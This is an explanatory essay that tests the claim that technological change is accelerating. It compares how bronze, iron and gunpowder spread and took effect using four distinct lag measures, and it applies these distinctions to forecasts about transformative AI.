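# How Fast Major Technologies Have Spread, from Bronze to Nuclear Weapons, and What This Says About AI

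## The claim, and four things "pace" can mean

Accelerating change is the idea that major technologies have appeared at shorter and shorter intervals, and that each has spread and changed the world faster than the last. Since about 2000, its proponents have applied it mainly to artificial intelligence (AI). They reason that if the intervals keep shrinking, the next transformation should come within decades, and societies should feel its effects soon afterwards.

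People often make the case with metals and weapons. The first metal swords date from about 3300 BC and the Iron Age had begun by 1200 BC, according to Discover's *From Stone Tools to Guns*, a magazine timeline, so the Bronze Age lasted about two thousand years. (Penn State's *Why Did it Take So Long*, a university course page, gives 3500 and 1000 BC, a gap four centuries longer.) Chinese alchemists had gunpowder by the ninth century AD, and the United States tested the first nuclear weapon roughly eleven hundred years later, in 1945. Steam power, electricity, flight and computing all fall within the last three centuries or so. On a single timeline, these dates bunch up towards the present.

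The boldest version comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. Kurzweil estimates that sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By AD 1000 a "paradigm shift", meaning a fundamental change of method, took a century or two, and by 2001 it took a few years, with the time halving every decade. Kurzweil attributes this acceleration to people using the tools from one round of invention to make the next. Kurzweil notes elsewhere that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper, and now they set a few high-level parameters and let computers work out the rest.

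Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023), by the economist Max Roser, is more careful and proposes no law. Several thousand years separated agriculture, writing and the wheel, but only 66 years separated the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 from the moon landing, and many people lived through both. Roser argues that intelligence is the main driver of innovation, so if AI supplies some of it, change that now takes decades might happen within a year.

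The strongest version of the argument does not depend on any one pair of dates, because the gaps seem to shrink in communication and flight as well as in weapons. There is also a plausible cause, which should act more strongly once machines do part of the inventing.

### Three claims that can come apart

The conclusion rests on three claims: that major technologies arrive closer together, that each spreads faster than the last, and that each changes society faster. People often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three. The foreword to the *World Intellectual Property Report* (2026), published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, is a typical example. WIPO writes that the telegraph, which dates from the 1840s, took decades to spread worldwide, while the chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million users in a month. (The usual figure is two months.) This comparison is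 evidence about how fast technologies spread, but not about how soon another technology as important as either will arrive, or what those 100 million people did with ChatGPT.

Technologies can spread faster even as major new ones appear less often. The economist Robert Gordon argues that inventions like electric lighting and running water were easy gains, and that fewer of that size remain. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) weighs this view against hopes for AI. WIPO estimates that the average time for a technology to reach a country fell from almost 50 years for the telegraph to under 20 for the cellphone. These estimates are compatible with Gordon's argument, since they measure how fast technologies spread rather than how often major ones appear.

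Large changes can also come without much spread. Nuclear weapons altered relations between the great powers within a few years, though only a handful of states have built them. Britain, by contrast, had steam engines throughout the eighteenth century without large gains in productivity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work Kishtainy summarises, found that the gains came only after 1830, because the sectors that ran on steam were at first a small part of the economy.

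The same history gives some support to the popular claim about faster change. Computers and communications technology raised productivity sooner than steam had, and by more, even though many economists found the gains disappointing at the time. Kishtainy concludes that societies have become better at using new technologies. But this conclusion concerns productivity in rich economies, and it would be a stretch to extend it back to the Bronze Age.

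### Four measures

Testing the claims separately takes four measures, which the telephone can illustrate.

- The *transition interval* is the number of years between the arrival of one major technology and the arrival of the next. The telegraph came into use in the 1840s and Alexander Graham Bell's telephone in 1876, an interval of a little over thirty years.
- The *gestation lag* runs from the discovery behind a technology to its first effective use. Michael Faraday showed in 1831 that a changing magnetic field produces a current in a wire, which is the principle of Bell's instrument, so the telephone's gestation took about 45 years.
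- The *spread lag* runs from first use anywhere to use in another given society. Japan opened its first public telephone service, between Tokyo and Yokohama, in 1890, fourteen years after Bell's first call.
- The *transformation lag* runs from adoption to large effects on war, output or social order. About half of American households still had no telephone at the end of the Second World War, so customs that assume everyone can be reached by phone took some seventy years or more to form.

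Published figures do not always start from the same point. WIPO's "adoption lag", for instance, runs from a technology's invention to its first recorded adoption in a country, so it can include a few years of gestation.

A society that gets a technology from elsewhere waits through both the spread lag and the transformation lag, so faster spread can shorten only part of the wait. Suppose a technology takes fifty years to reach a country and another sixty to change how people there work. If it arrived immediately, the total wait would fall from 110 years to 60, a cut of less than half. AI chatbots come close to this case, since people in virtually every country could try ChatGPT within days of its release. Any remaining delay must come from the transformation lag.

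### How a technology fills a society

Spread within a society usually follows an S-shaped curve: slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few potential users remain. Zvi Griliches, an economist, established the pattern in 1957 by tracking the share of corn acreage that farmers in each American state planted with hybrid seed. Iowa's farmers had switched almost completely before Alabama's had properly begun. The standard formula for such a curve is the logistic one,

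share at time *t* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *m*))),

where *K* is the ceiling, *b* is the steepness and *m* is the year in which the share reaches half the ceiling. "Faster" can therefore mean an earlier start or a steeper climb, and neither implies a higher ceiling.

Adoption starts slowly because potential adopters wait to see how the pioneers fare, and they need to be convinced that the technology is reliable and worth its cost. They stop hesitating once enough neighbours have it and prices and infrastructure have improved. WIPO cautions that the S-curve only describes this pattern. Economists fit it after the fact, it does not explain what sets off the acceleration, and many technologies spread in several waves as better versions replace earlier ones. Early data are also a poor guide to how far a technology will spread, because the bottom of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential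 growth and the same first few points are compatible with very different ceilings.

Adoption curves also count people who have a technology but barely use it. Intensity of use, meaning how much a society uses what it has adopted, is a separate quantity. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that newer technologies reached poor countries sooner. They also found that, contrary to what the popular argument would suggest, the gap in intensity of use between rich and poor countries generally widened from the nineteenth century through much of the twentieth. WIPO extended their data and found the gap narrowing for some recent technologies, such as 3G and 4G mobile networks and wind power.

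The same distinction matters in the dispute about AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months shows only curiosity about a new product, since two months is too short for people to change how they work. In 2025 slides, Narayanan reported that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Both numbers will have changed since then. A forecaster who looked only at the 40% would expect economic effects many times too large.

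### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Under exponential growth, a quantity rises by a constant percentage each year, so its doubling time never changes, though people who say that technology is growing "exponentially" often mean only that it is speeding up. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises as the quantity grows. In the simplest case, the growth rate is proportional to size, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

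The table shows a quantity that takes 100 years to double for the first time. The middle column shows an intermediate case, where the growth rate doubles every century regardless of the quantity's size.

| Doubling | Exponential (years) | Growth rate doubles every century (years) | Hyperbolic (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd | 100 | 58 | 50 |
| 3rd | 100 | 42 | 25 |
| 4th | 100 | 32 | 12.5 |
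| 5th | 100 | 26 | 6.25 |
| All five | 500 | 258 | 194 |

The hyperbolic column comes from the formula *x* = 200 / (200 − *t*), which has no value at year 200. The first doubling takes 100 years, the second 50, the third 25, and so on. These times add up to 200 years, so infinitely many doublings happen before year 200. No real quantity can do this, so any hyperbolic trend has to end before the date at which its formula has no value. The middle column also speeds up for ever, but it stays finite in every year.

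Kurzweil's theory belongs in the middle column. By his figures, computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. He describes this as exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth. His "singularity" is a time when change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow, and he says explicitly that growth rates remain finite throughout. But the middle column and the hyperbolic one are hard to tell apart from only the first two or three doublings, especially when dates are uncertain by centuries.

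Gaps between milestones can shrink without faster-than-exponential growth. Exponential growth brings milestones closer together if each takes the same absolute amount of progress, but spaces them evenly if each takes a doubling. So we can't infer much about the underlying curve from shrinking gaps unless we know how much progress separates the milestones, and there is no agreed way to measure that for bronze, iron and gunpowder.

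### General-purpose technologies and transformative AI

The popular list also mixes different kinds of thing. Economists call a technology general-purpose when people use it across most of an economy and it prompts many further inventions. Kishtainy contrasts this with a better bread oven, which makes only bakers more productive. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) uses a definition from the economist Richard Lipsey and colleagues, which adds that such a technology starts out with much room for improvement. Early versions are therefore poor, which is one reason to expect long transformation lags. Another is that the full benefit depends on reorganising work. Steam required moving workers into factories, electricity required rebuilding production lines, and computers required reshaping office administration.

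Lipsey's list of two dozen general-purpose technologies includes bronze and iron but not gunpowder or nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use nuclear weapons as their example of a technology that had an extreme effect on one narrow part of life, warfare and international relations, without being general-purpose. A shrinking interval between these technologies is hard to interpret because the later ones are of a different kind from the earlier ones.

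Forecasters who write about AI usually have something larger in mind than either. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Others define it more loosely, for example as AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. Karnofsky's definition usefully leaves open whether the system thinks like a human, but it sets a very high threshold. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plotted world output and war-making capacity over about four thousand years, and both curves bend sharply at the industrial revolution. They argue that electricity and the internal combustion engine did not, on their own, change civilisation as much.

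Because this definition is based on effects, it also changes what counts as arrival. Nuclear weapons "arrived" in 1945, when the first one worked. Transformative AI, read strictly, arrives only once the transition is under way, so a forecast of its date already includes a spread lag and at least part of a transformation lag. Comparing that date with 1945 makes AI look later than it would if both dates were measured the same way.

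AI has not yet caused a transition of this kind, and history has only two of the required size, far too few to show a trend. Forecasters therefore rely on the wider record of steam, electricity and other inventions, which is the only evidence about how societies absorb powerful technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that record as the default guide to AI, because benefits and risks come from deployment, and deployment depends on people, firms and laws that a better model does not change. Kishtainy thinks the comparison might hold even if machines could improve themselves, since much of the economy is physical and people would still be needed for work such as cutting hair and soothing toddlers.

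*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI's impacts may well arrive gradually at first, but that this would not show that AI belongs with past technologies. This limited point is sound, because a slow curve and a hyperbolic one can look alike early on. The mechanism behind the growth would distinguish them. In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, Crawford attributes past acceleration to feedback, in which growth improves the means of growth. AI could strengthen that feedback or run into the limits that slowed earlier technologies. The record of those limits starts with bronze and iron, the only pair in the popular series that people used as everyday tools as well as weapons.

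## Bronze and iron

Bronze is copper alloyed with another metal, usually tin. Mixing one part tin with nine parts copper lowers the melting point, makes the metal easier to cast and turns it from red to golden yellow. Archaeologists use the term "tin bronze" to distinguish this alloy from copper containing arsenic, which has similar advantages and which smiths in many places were already working.

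### The first bronze

The oldest known tin bronze is a piece of foil from Pločnik, a prehistoric village in southern Serbia. *Tainted ores and the rise of tin bronzes in Eurasia* (Radivojević, Rehren and colleagues, 2013) reports that it lay on the floor of a house next to a copper workshop, in a layer from about 4650 BC. It contains 11.7% tin, and someone may once have wrapped it around a pot. The foil is dated by its layer, so the date holds only if the foil lay undisturbed. *Context is everything* (Šljivar and Borić, 2014), a published comment on the paper, also focuses on archaeological context.

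Radivojević and colleagues also make a chemical argument. The foil shares an unusual mix of impurities with fourteen poorly dated bronze objects from Serbia and Bulgaria, and later bronzes from those countries lack it. But they also mention 25 bronzes from Croatia and Bosnia with a similar mix, dating from the early second millennium BC, so the chemistry is better evidence for a type of ore than for a date.

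The villagers probably smelted a mineral that contains both copper and tin, rather than adding tin to copper. The mineral is black and green, like the copper ores they already favoured. They may have wanted the bronze mainly because it looked like gold, which people in the region had just begun to use. Production faded towards the end of the fifth millennium BC, when the gold-using societies of Bulgaria collapsed.

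Tin bronze next appears in Mesopotamia and Anatolia (the Asian part of modern Turkey) early in the third millennium BC, as pins and flat axes with up to 10% tin. Radivojević and colleagues treat this as a separate invention. So the earliest bronze did not lead to later bronze-making, and it makes more sense to measure the metal's spread from about 2900 BC, when Near Eastern smiths began to use it regularly.

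### How fast bronze travelled

The regular use of bronze is conventionally dated to about 2200 BC in Britain and about 1700 BC in both Scandinavia and the Yellow River valley of China, although archaeologists often date a single bronze knife from north-western China to about 3000 BC. Bosnia and the Croatian coast, some 800 kilometres from western Anatolia, had bronze by about 1900 BC. If it came from western Anatolia, it spread at about 0.8 kilometres a year. A person could walk that distance in five or six weeks. If it came from southern Mesopotamia, it travelled more than three times as far, at nearly 3 kilometres a year.

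Even this is generous, because the bronzes from Bosnia and Croatia were probably made from local ore, and perhaps only the idea travelled. Britain is about 2,500 kilometres from western Anatolia and got bronze roughly 700 years later, a rate of about 3.5 kilometres a year. It had bronze before Bosnia, which is a third as far from Anatolia. Bronze spread first to places with ore or good connections (Cornwall has tin) and took centuries to reach some of the places in between.

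Tin was the main obstacle to the spread of bronze. Mesopotamia and Anatolia, where early bronzes have been found, have no large tin deposits, and the known Bronze Age tin workings are in Iran, Afghanistan, Uzbekistan and Tajikistan. In the nineteenth century BC, Assyrian merchants carried tin by donkey to Kanesh in central Anatolia. A ship that sank off Uluburun, on the Turkish coast, in the late fourteenth century BC was carrying about ten tonnes of copper and one of tin, almost exactly the proportions for bronze. A community at the far end of such a route needed something to trade and regular shipments. Kings of the period wrote to each other to complain about late or short deliveries.

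Bronze-working skills also spread slowly. Bronze behaves differently from copper when hammered, and smiths have to reheat it at higher temperatures (500 to 800°C for the Pločnik foil) to keep it workable. People learned these skills from one another, and a small community could lose them. Radivojević and colleagues suggest that falling population may explain why the Balkan craft died out.

Tin bronze was also only modestly better than arsenical copper, so anyone who had decent arsenical copper had little reason to pay for tin from Central Asia. In third-millennium Serbia, metalworkers used copper with about 1% arsenic and almost no tin. Those in Bulgaria mostly kept to copper and arsenical copper until the second millennium, a thousand years after tin bronze had become established in neighboring Anatolia.

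Some regions never had a Bronze Age. Rajan and Sivanantham (2025) explain in *Antiquity of Iron* that southern India had too little workable copper ore for a proper Copper Age. Bronze appears there mostly in graves that also contain iron, and they think it was imported. Most of Africa south of the Sahara also went from stone to iron without a bronze stage. Smiths in the Andes developed bronze independently and never smelted iron. The sequence from bronze to iron that opens the popular argument therefore describes only parts of Eurasia and North Africa, and only loosely.

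### How smelting iron differs from casting bronze

Bronze melts at roughly 1,000°C, so casters could melt it and pour it into moulds. Iron melts at about 1,540°C, which furnaces in the ancient Near East could not reach, so smelters there had to extract it as a solid. They heated iron ore with charcoal and used bellows to blow in air. The burning charcoal gave off carbon monoxide, which removed the oxygen from the ore and left a spongy lump of solid iron, called a bloom, full of molten waste, or slag. A smith then hammered the hot bloom to drive out the slag and forged each object by hand.

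Smelting iron was slow and produced little. Rajan and Sivanantham summarise a nineteenth-century account of the simplest Indian furnaces, clay cylinders two to four feet high that needed four to six hours of steady pumping per batch. Excavators at Tell Hammeh in Jordan, the most complete early smelting site, estimate that it produced only 50 to 100 kilograms of iron a year in the tenth and ninth centuries BC.

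Iron-smelting probably grew out of copper-smelting. Copper and iron ores often occur together, and raw copper from ancient furnaces can contain more than 20% iron. At Kvemo Bolnisi, a site in Georgia, smelters deliberately added iron-rich minerals to get more copper out of their ore, according to a study by the archaeologist Nathaniel Erb-Satullo and colleagues, reported in The Debrief. The researchers think such experiments may have been a step towards smelting iron. This is a small, early example of the feedback Kurzweil describes, though it took a very long time to work.

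### Why early iron was no better than bronze

Plain iron is not much harder than bronze with 10% tin, especially if the smith has hammered the bronze cold. To be clearly better than bronze, iron has to absorb carbon, which makes it steel, and then be quenched (cooled very fast). Scholars long assumed that early smiths did both and that iron weapons gave their owners an advantage. One older theory held that invaders with iron weapons destroyed the palace states of the eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BC.

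Laboratory work from the 1960s onwards has mostly contradicted this. A study of 51 iron objects from Cyprus found carbon in many of them, but only two knives looked quenched, and other specialists doubt even those. A pick from Mount Adir in Israel was for years the best example of properly hardened steel from the twelfth century BC, until archaeologists redated it to the second century BC. Most early iron from the southern Levant (roughly modern Israel, Palestine and Jordan) has less than 0.3% carbon, which probably got there by accident. Penn Museum's *The Emergence of Iron Use at Hasanlu*, about a site in north-western Iran, also concludes that early iron was probably no more efficient than the best bronze, and that forging each piece by hand took many hours.

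Some evidence of quenching may have disappeared, because quenching hardens the edge of a blade most and the edge rusts away first. Even so, the simplest reading is that smiths learned to make good steel because iron had become common, not the other way round.

Iron's advantage was its abundance. By weight, the earth's crust contains about a thousand times as much iron as copper, and tin is scarcer still. In 1971 the British archaeologist Anthony Snodgrass argued that Greek smiths turned to iron because copper and tin ran short between about 1025 and 950 BC, when Greece's contact with Cyprus declined. Others extended the idea to the whole eastern Mediterranean and tied the shortage to the collapse of the palace states in the twelfth century BC. The theory was popular for about twenty years, but the evidence for a shortage is poor. Cyprus, the main supplier of copper, seems to have expanded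 its industry in the thirteenth and twelfth centuries BC, and the bronzes of the period contain as much tin as before.

Many archaeologists now prefer a weaker version of this explanation, in which the small states that replaced the old empires adopted iron because they could get it locally. This fits the Levant well but the South Caucasus less well, because that region escaped the collapse and its copper-smelters worked at many small, scattered sites without palace control.

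### From ornament to ordinary weapon

In 1980, Snodgrass also proposed a three-stage scheme that archaeologists still use. In the first stage, iron is rare and used for ornament and ceremony. In the second, people make working blades from it, but bronze remains the usual metal. In the third, iron becomes the normal material for tools and weapons, though bronze may remain in use for other purposes.

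The first stage of iron's spread lasted a very long time. The oldest known iron objects are nine beads from graves at Gerzeh in Egypt, hammered from meteorites in about 3400 to 3100 BC. The dagger in Tutankhamun's tomb, from the fourteenth century BC, is also meteoritic. The evidence for smelted iron in central Anatolia soon after 2000 BC is a few corroded objects, one small lump of slag and merchants' records from Kanesh. Traders there sometimes bought iron for forty times its weight in silver. *The Advent of a Technology* describes Hittite royal inventories from the seventeenth to fourteenth centuries BC that seem to list smelted iron, nearly a thousand years before it was common in Europe.

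In the thirteenth century BC the Hittite king Hattušili III apologised to an Assyrian king for having no good iron to send. He wrote that it was a bad time to produce it, and he enclosed a single blade. The letter seems to reflect an unreliable supply of iron, though historians once took it as proof that the Hittites had a monopoly on a secret weapon.

The thirteenth century BC is also the conventional date for iron on a significant scale in Anatolia. The BBC's *Did Iron Age 'begin' in India?* repeats this date, while Archaeology Magazine's *Where Did the Iron Age Begin?* (2025) gives 1380 BC. The finds don't strongly support either date. Nobody has found substantial remains of iron furnaces or slag heaps in the Near East from before 1000 BC, and the first large collection of iron from central Anatolia, at Gordion, dates from the ninth century BC.

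Iron blades first became common in Cyprus and the Levant in the twelfth and eleventh centuries BC, often in shapes copied from bronze ones. Yahalom-Mack and Eliyahu-Behar, in *The Transition from Bronze to Iron in Canaan*, made a new count of iron and bronze objects from well-dated layers and dated the main jump in the intensity of iron use to the tenth and ninth centuries. By the late eighth century the Assyrians were stockpiling enormous quantities of iron at Khorsabad, in northern Iraq, and had largely stopped using bronze for many kinds of object.

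Egypt adopted iron much more slowly. It had meteoritic iron before almost anyone else, but iron became common in Egypt only around the Assyrian invasions of the seventh century BC. Egypt traded constantly with the Levant, so distance doesn't explain the delay. Egyptians probably knew about smelted iron for centuries but saw no need for it.

South of the Sahara, most early smelting sites date from 800 to 400 BC, a period in which radiocarbon dating can hardly distinguish one century from another. Some archaeologists date sites in West and Central Africa to before 2000 BC, but others reject those dates, so it remains unclear whether Africans invented iron smelting independently. Iron reached southern Africa only in the early centuries AD.

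The next table compares bronze and iron in regions with conventional dates for both. The iron dates for China and Europe come from Rajan and Sivanantham.

| Region | Bronze (BC) | Years after 2900 BC | Iron (BC) | Years after 1300 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2200 | 700 | 800 | 500 |
| China | 1700 | 1,200 | 900 | 400 |
| Scandinavia | 1700 | 1,200 | 600–500 | 700–800 |

Iron spread faster than bronze in all three, which supports the popular argument. It helped that ore was available almost everywhere and that the smiths, customers and trade routes of the Bronze Age were already in place. The result depends on the starting date, since counting iron from its first smelting, around 1900 BC, adds 600 years to each lag and removes most of its advantage. But comparing regular use of both metals seems fairer than comparing iron's earliest trials with bronze's regular use.

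### The Tamil Nadu dates

The table leaves out India because ironworking may have begun there independently. Several sites in the northern state of Uttar Pradesh have iron from about 1800 to 1600 BC, only slightly later than the first smelted iron in Anatolia. In January 2025, M. K. Stalin, chief minister of the southern state of Tamil Nadu, made a much larger claim. He released a report by Rajan and Sivanantham and declared that the Iron Age had begun on Tamil soil, according to ThePrint's *Tamil Nadu's Iron Age report is a turning point in Indian archaeology*.

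The report brings together 20 dates from six sites and five laboratories. Thirteen come from accelerator mass spectrometry, a form of radiocarbon dating that counts the carbon-14 atoms left in a sample to find out when a plant or animal died. Most of these samples were charcoal, and the rest were one iron object and some rice and millet from burial urns. The other seven dates come from optically stimulated luminescence, which measures the radiation that mineral grains in a pottery fragment have absorbed since the pot was fired.

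The famous dates of 2953, 3259 and 3345 BC all come from charcoal at one site, Sivagalai, although press reports, including the BBC's, attributed them to six sites. Archaeologists at Sivagalai exposed 160 burial urns and collected more than 85 iron objects, such as knives, arrowheads, axes and swords, from inside and around the urns.

One urn shows the difficulty. Radiocarbon dating put its charcoal at 3259 BC, but two laboratories dated its pottery to 2459 and 2427 BC, with errors of 358 and 402 years. Rajan and Sivanantham say that all three results fall in the middle of the third millennium, but they use the charcoal's raw radiocarbon age, equivalent to 2590 BC, without the standard correction for past changes in atmospheric carbon-14. After correction, the charcoal is about 800 years older than the pot, a gap of roughly two standard errors. Charcoal can easily be older than the grave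 because it may come from the heart of an old tree or from an earlier fire.

Seeds are safer to date, since they live for a single season. Among the 20 dates, all four from seeds fall between about 1450 and 1000 BC, and all those before 1650 BC come from charcoal or pottery. In another urn in the same trench at Sivagalai, rice gave 1155 BC and the pottery 1284 BC, so the methods can agree. The later seed dates don't refute the early dates, because the seeds come from different urns, which may be younger. The pottery also deserves some weight. Leaving out that younger urn, the six luminescence dates from pottery run from 2459 to 1836 BC, with errors of 300 to 400 years. On that evidence, Tamil Nadu had iron at least as early as Anatolia was smelting it, though not necessarily in the fourth millennium BC.

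Dating the iron directly has not settled the matter. Two samples from one sword at Thelunganur were dated to 2900–2627 BC and 1435–1233 BC, and Rajan and Sivanantham accept the later range, with reservations. An iron object from Mangadu gave 1604–1416 BC. There is also no furnace or slag from the third millennium BC to show that people were smelting ore then. According to Archaeology Magazine, the team had not yet analysed the chemical composition of the Sivagalai objects when the dates came out.

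Several archaeologists praised the work and called for further research. Parth Chauhan, of the Indian Institute of Science Education and Research, told the BBC that the finds would be among the world's earliest if rigorous study confirmed them, and that iron technology probably emerged independently in several regions. Katragadda Paddayya called them "just the starting point" and wants archaeologists to look for the sites where the iron was produced. Rabindra Kumar Mohanty, in a comment printed in the report, recommends dating carbon extracted from the iron objects. In *Fresh findings on iron should be viewed*, Rajan told Sivapriyan that the team had never expected a date as early as 3345 BC.

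The Wire's *Recent History Shows Attaching Regional Pride to Archaeological Findings Only Muddies Waters* criticizes the habit of announcing finds at press conferences before peer review. No peer-reviewed assessment of the Sivagalai dates appears to have been published by late 2026. The state archaeology department and the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar plan a joint study of Tamil Nadu's Iron Age sites, according to Hindustan Times' *India's longest Iron Age spear, 8 ft long, discovered in Tamil Nadu*.

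### The four measures for bronze and iron

The ranges below leave out the Sivagalai dates. They place the start of regular use at 3000–2700 BC for bronze and 1300–1000 BC for iron, except for the spread lags, which come from the table above.

| Measure | Bronze | Iron |
|---|---|---|
| Transition interval | 1,400–2,000 years, to iron | 1,800–2,200 years, to gunpowder |
| Gestation lag | 350–2,300 years | 500–1,000 years |
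| Spread lag | 700–1,200 years | 400–800 years |
| Transformation lag | 1,000–1,300 years | 300–600 years |

Estimates of bronze's gestation lag vary widely because the end point depends on what counts as effective use. The lag starts with copper smelting in Serbia around 5000 BC and can end with either the Pločnik foil or regular use of bronze in the Near East.

The transformation lags are the least certain numbers. For bronze, the lag ends with the large-scale metals trade that linked the states of the second millennium BC, and it is hard to say how much of this was due to bronze. For iron, it ends with the Assyrian empire of the eighth century BC, which equipped itself with iron in bulk. Iron's effects on farming, and the wider growth in weaponry that statistical studies link to iron and cavalry, took longer to appear in most places.

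Iron spread and took effect faster than bronze, and it probably had a shorter gestation. But the intervals between these major technologies did not shrink. The gap between iron and gunpowder was at least as long as the gap between bronze and iron, and if the Sivagalai dates hold, iron appeared at the same time as bronze or earlier.

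## Gunpowder

Gunpowder is a mixture of saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal. Saltpetre gives off oxygen when heated, so the mixture burns without air, and in a closed space it burns fast enough to burst a container or push a shot out of a tube. The fuel of a nuclear weapon releases millions of times more energy per kilogram, but gunpowder was the only practical explosive for about a thousand years.

The popular timeline gives gunpowder a single date in the ninth century, roughly when Chinese alchemists learned of it. Armies took longer to use it, and longer still to win campaigns with it. Whether a weapon was decisive is always a judgement, since other things contribute to any victory, but a chronology that leaves out decisive use is misleading.

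### From the alchemists to the gun

The ninth-century date comes from a Taoist text, the *Zhenyuan miaodao yaolüe*, which warns that people who heated saltpetre and sulphur with honey had burned their hands and faces, and in one case burned a house. The text is attributed to a third-century alchemist, but the surviving version dates from about 950, and scholars think most of its contents are a century or so older. *Firearms* (Chase 2003), a history of guns up to 1700, says the earliest known formula "probably" dates from the 800s.

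A chronicle mentions "flying fire" at a siege in 904, and a writer later in that century took this to mean arrows and bombs carrying gunpowder. The evidence is firmer for the eleventh century. Between 1040 and 1044, Song dynasty officials compiled a military manual, the *Wujing zongyao*, with the first gunpowder formulas meant for weapons. The oldest surviving copy is a sixteenth-century reprint, though most historians accept the formulas as original.

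The next step was the fire lance, a spear with a tube of gunpowder that spouted flame at close range. Defenders of the city of De'an used fire lances in 1132 to burn the besiegers' equipment, and a Buddhist painting of about 950 may show an earlier one. According to *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (Andrade 2016), the Song commander Wei Sheng mounted fire lances on several hundred carts in 1163, and the court had other units copy him. When the Mongols attacked Kaifeng in 1232, the defenders had fire lances and iron bombs. They held out for months, but the city fell the next year.

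Chase defines a gun as a device that uses the explosive force of gunpowder to drive a projectile out of a tube. The oldest surviving gun is a bronze barrel from Manchuria. It has no inscription, but archaeologists date it to about 1288 because armies fought nearby in 1287 and 1288. A gun from Shangdu, the Mongols' summer capital, carries a date equivalent to 1298. Chase mentions a twelfth-century sculpture in Sichuan that seems to show a figure holding a firearm. If it does, guns are about 150 years older than the Manchurian barrel, but other historians doubt that it does.

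Europeans knew of gunpowder by 1267, when the English friar Roger Bacon described it. In February 1326 the government of Florence ordered cannon and iron shot, and an English manuscript of about the same date shows a vase-shaped gun shooting an arrow. The gun seems to have crossed Eurasia in about 38 years, counting from the date of the oldest surviving one, but it probably took longer because that gun is unlikely to be the first one made. The Mongol empire, which at its height ran from Korea to Russia, is the obvious route, but nobody has traced the gun's path across it. Reliable evidence of guns in Iran and Russia is later than in Italy, so a few historians have argued that Europeans invented the gun independently. Chase and most others think it came from China.

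### When guns began to win campaigns

Early European guns did little harm. The English had some at Crécy in 1346, but their archers won the battle. Gunfounders then spent a century making guns bigger and powder stronger, mainly for knocking down walls. In 1449 and 1450 the French took back Normandy from the English in about a year, and many towns surrendered once the siege guns were in place. In 1453, about 125 years after the Florentine order, the Ottomans bombarded the land walls of Constantinople for seven weeks before storming the city.

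China had far more guns at this time. *Chinese Volley Fire and Metanarratives of World History* (Noordam 2023) describes a battle in the south-west in 1388, when Mu Ying, a commander of the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), faced war elephants. He drew up his men in three lines with cannon, handguns, rockets and fire arrows, and they broke the charge by firing in sequence. Andrade writes that in the 1400s the Ming had more troops in gun units than England, France and Burgundy had soldiers of any kind.

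According to Chase, the Ottomans and the Indians had guns no later than the 1400s and got them directly or indirectly from Europe. Ottoman use probably began in the 1390s or a little before. Historians usually treat the battle of Panipat in 1526 as the turning point in India. There Babur, founder of the Mughal empire, beat the much larger army of the sultan of Delhi with cannon and matchlocks firing from behind a line of carts. His cavalry also contributed much to the victory.

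### Japan and New Zealand

The Japanese encountered gunpowder in 1274, when Mongol invaders threw bombs at them. They did very little with it for more than two and a half centuries, although the Koreans, their closest neighbours, were making guns in the 1300s. Portuguese traders brought matchlock muskets to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. (Chase gives 1542, as do some Portuguese writers.) The local lord bought two, and Japanese smiths were soon making many copies.

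In 1575 the warlord Oda Nobunaga placed his gunners behind palisades at Nagashino and shot down the attacking forces of the Takeda clan, who were famous for their cavalry. Some manuscripts of the main chronicle give the number of guns as 1,000 and others as 3,000. In the best-known account, his men fired in rotating ranks, so that some were always shooting while others reloaded. Noordam notes that some scholars now doubt this, though Japanese armies certainly used the method before 1600.

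The whole process took 32 years, and two reasons are usually given for its speed. Europeans had already spent two centuries making guns lighter and more reliable before the musket reached Japan. Japan had also been in a civil war since 1467, so any lord who ignored a useful weapon risked losing his land to a neighbour who adopted it.

The order of events suggests that both reasons were needed. Between 1467 and 1543 Japan was at war and Chinese and Korean handguns were a short sea crossing away, but hardly any lord took them up, so war alone wasn't enough. After 1615 the country was at peace, and by Chase's account the Japanese neglected firearms although they had mastered them. Japan also had excellent metalworkers, without whom the lords would have had to keep buying guns from the Portuguese.

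Māori in New Zealand had to buy their guns. Apart from a clash with a Dutch expedition in 1642, they first encountered guns in 1769, when James Cook's crew fired on them. The first battle in which a Māori force is known to have used muskets was at Moremonui in about 1807. Ngāpuhi, a northern people, had only a few muskets and lost when their enemies rushed them as they reloaded.

Hongi Hika, a Ngāpuhi leader who survived that defeat, visited England in 1820. On the way home he traded the presents from his visit for several hundred muskets in Sydney. From 1821 he led campaigns across the North Island against peoples who had almost none. Potatoes, another import, helped by feeding war parties on much longer expeditions. These campaigns and the fighting that followed are known as the Musket Wars. Estimates of the dead vary widely, but a common figure is 20,000, out of a population of perhaps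 100,000. The wars died down in the 1830s, partly because all the survivors had muskets by then.

The table counts the spread lag from 1288, the date of the oldest surviving gun.

| Region | Gunpowder known | Guns in use | Spread lag (years) | Guns decisive | Years from use to decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 800s | 1280s | – | 1388 | 100 |
| Europe | 1267 | 1326 | 38 | 1449–53 | 125 |
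| Ottoman Empire | by 1300 | 1390s | 100 | 1453 | 60 |
| India | 1200s | 1400s | 110–210 | 1526 | 25–125 |
| Japan | 1274 | 1543 | 255 | 1575 | 32 |
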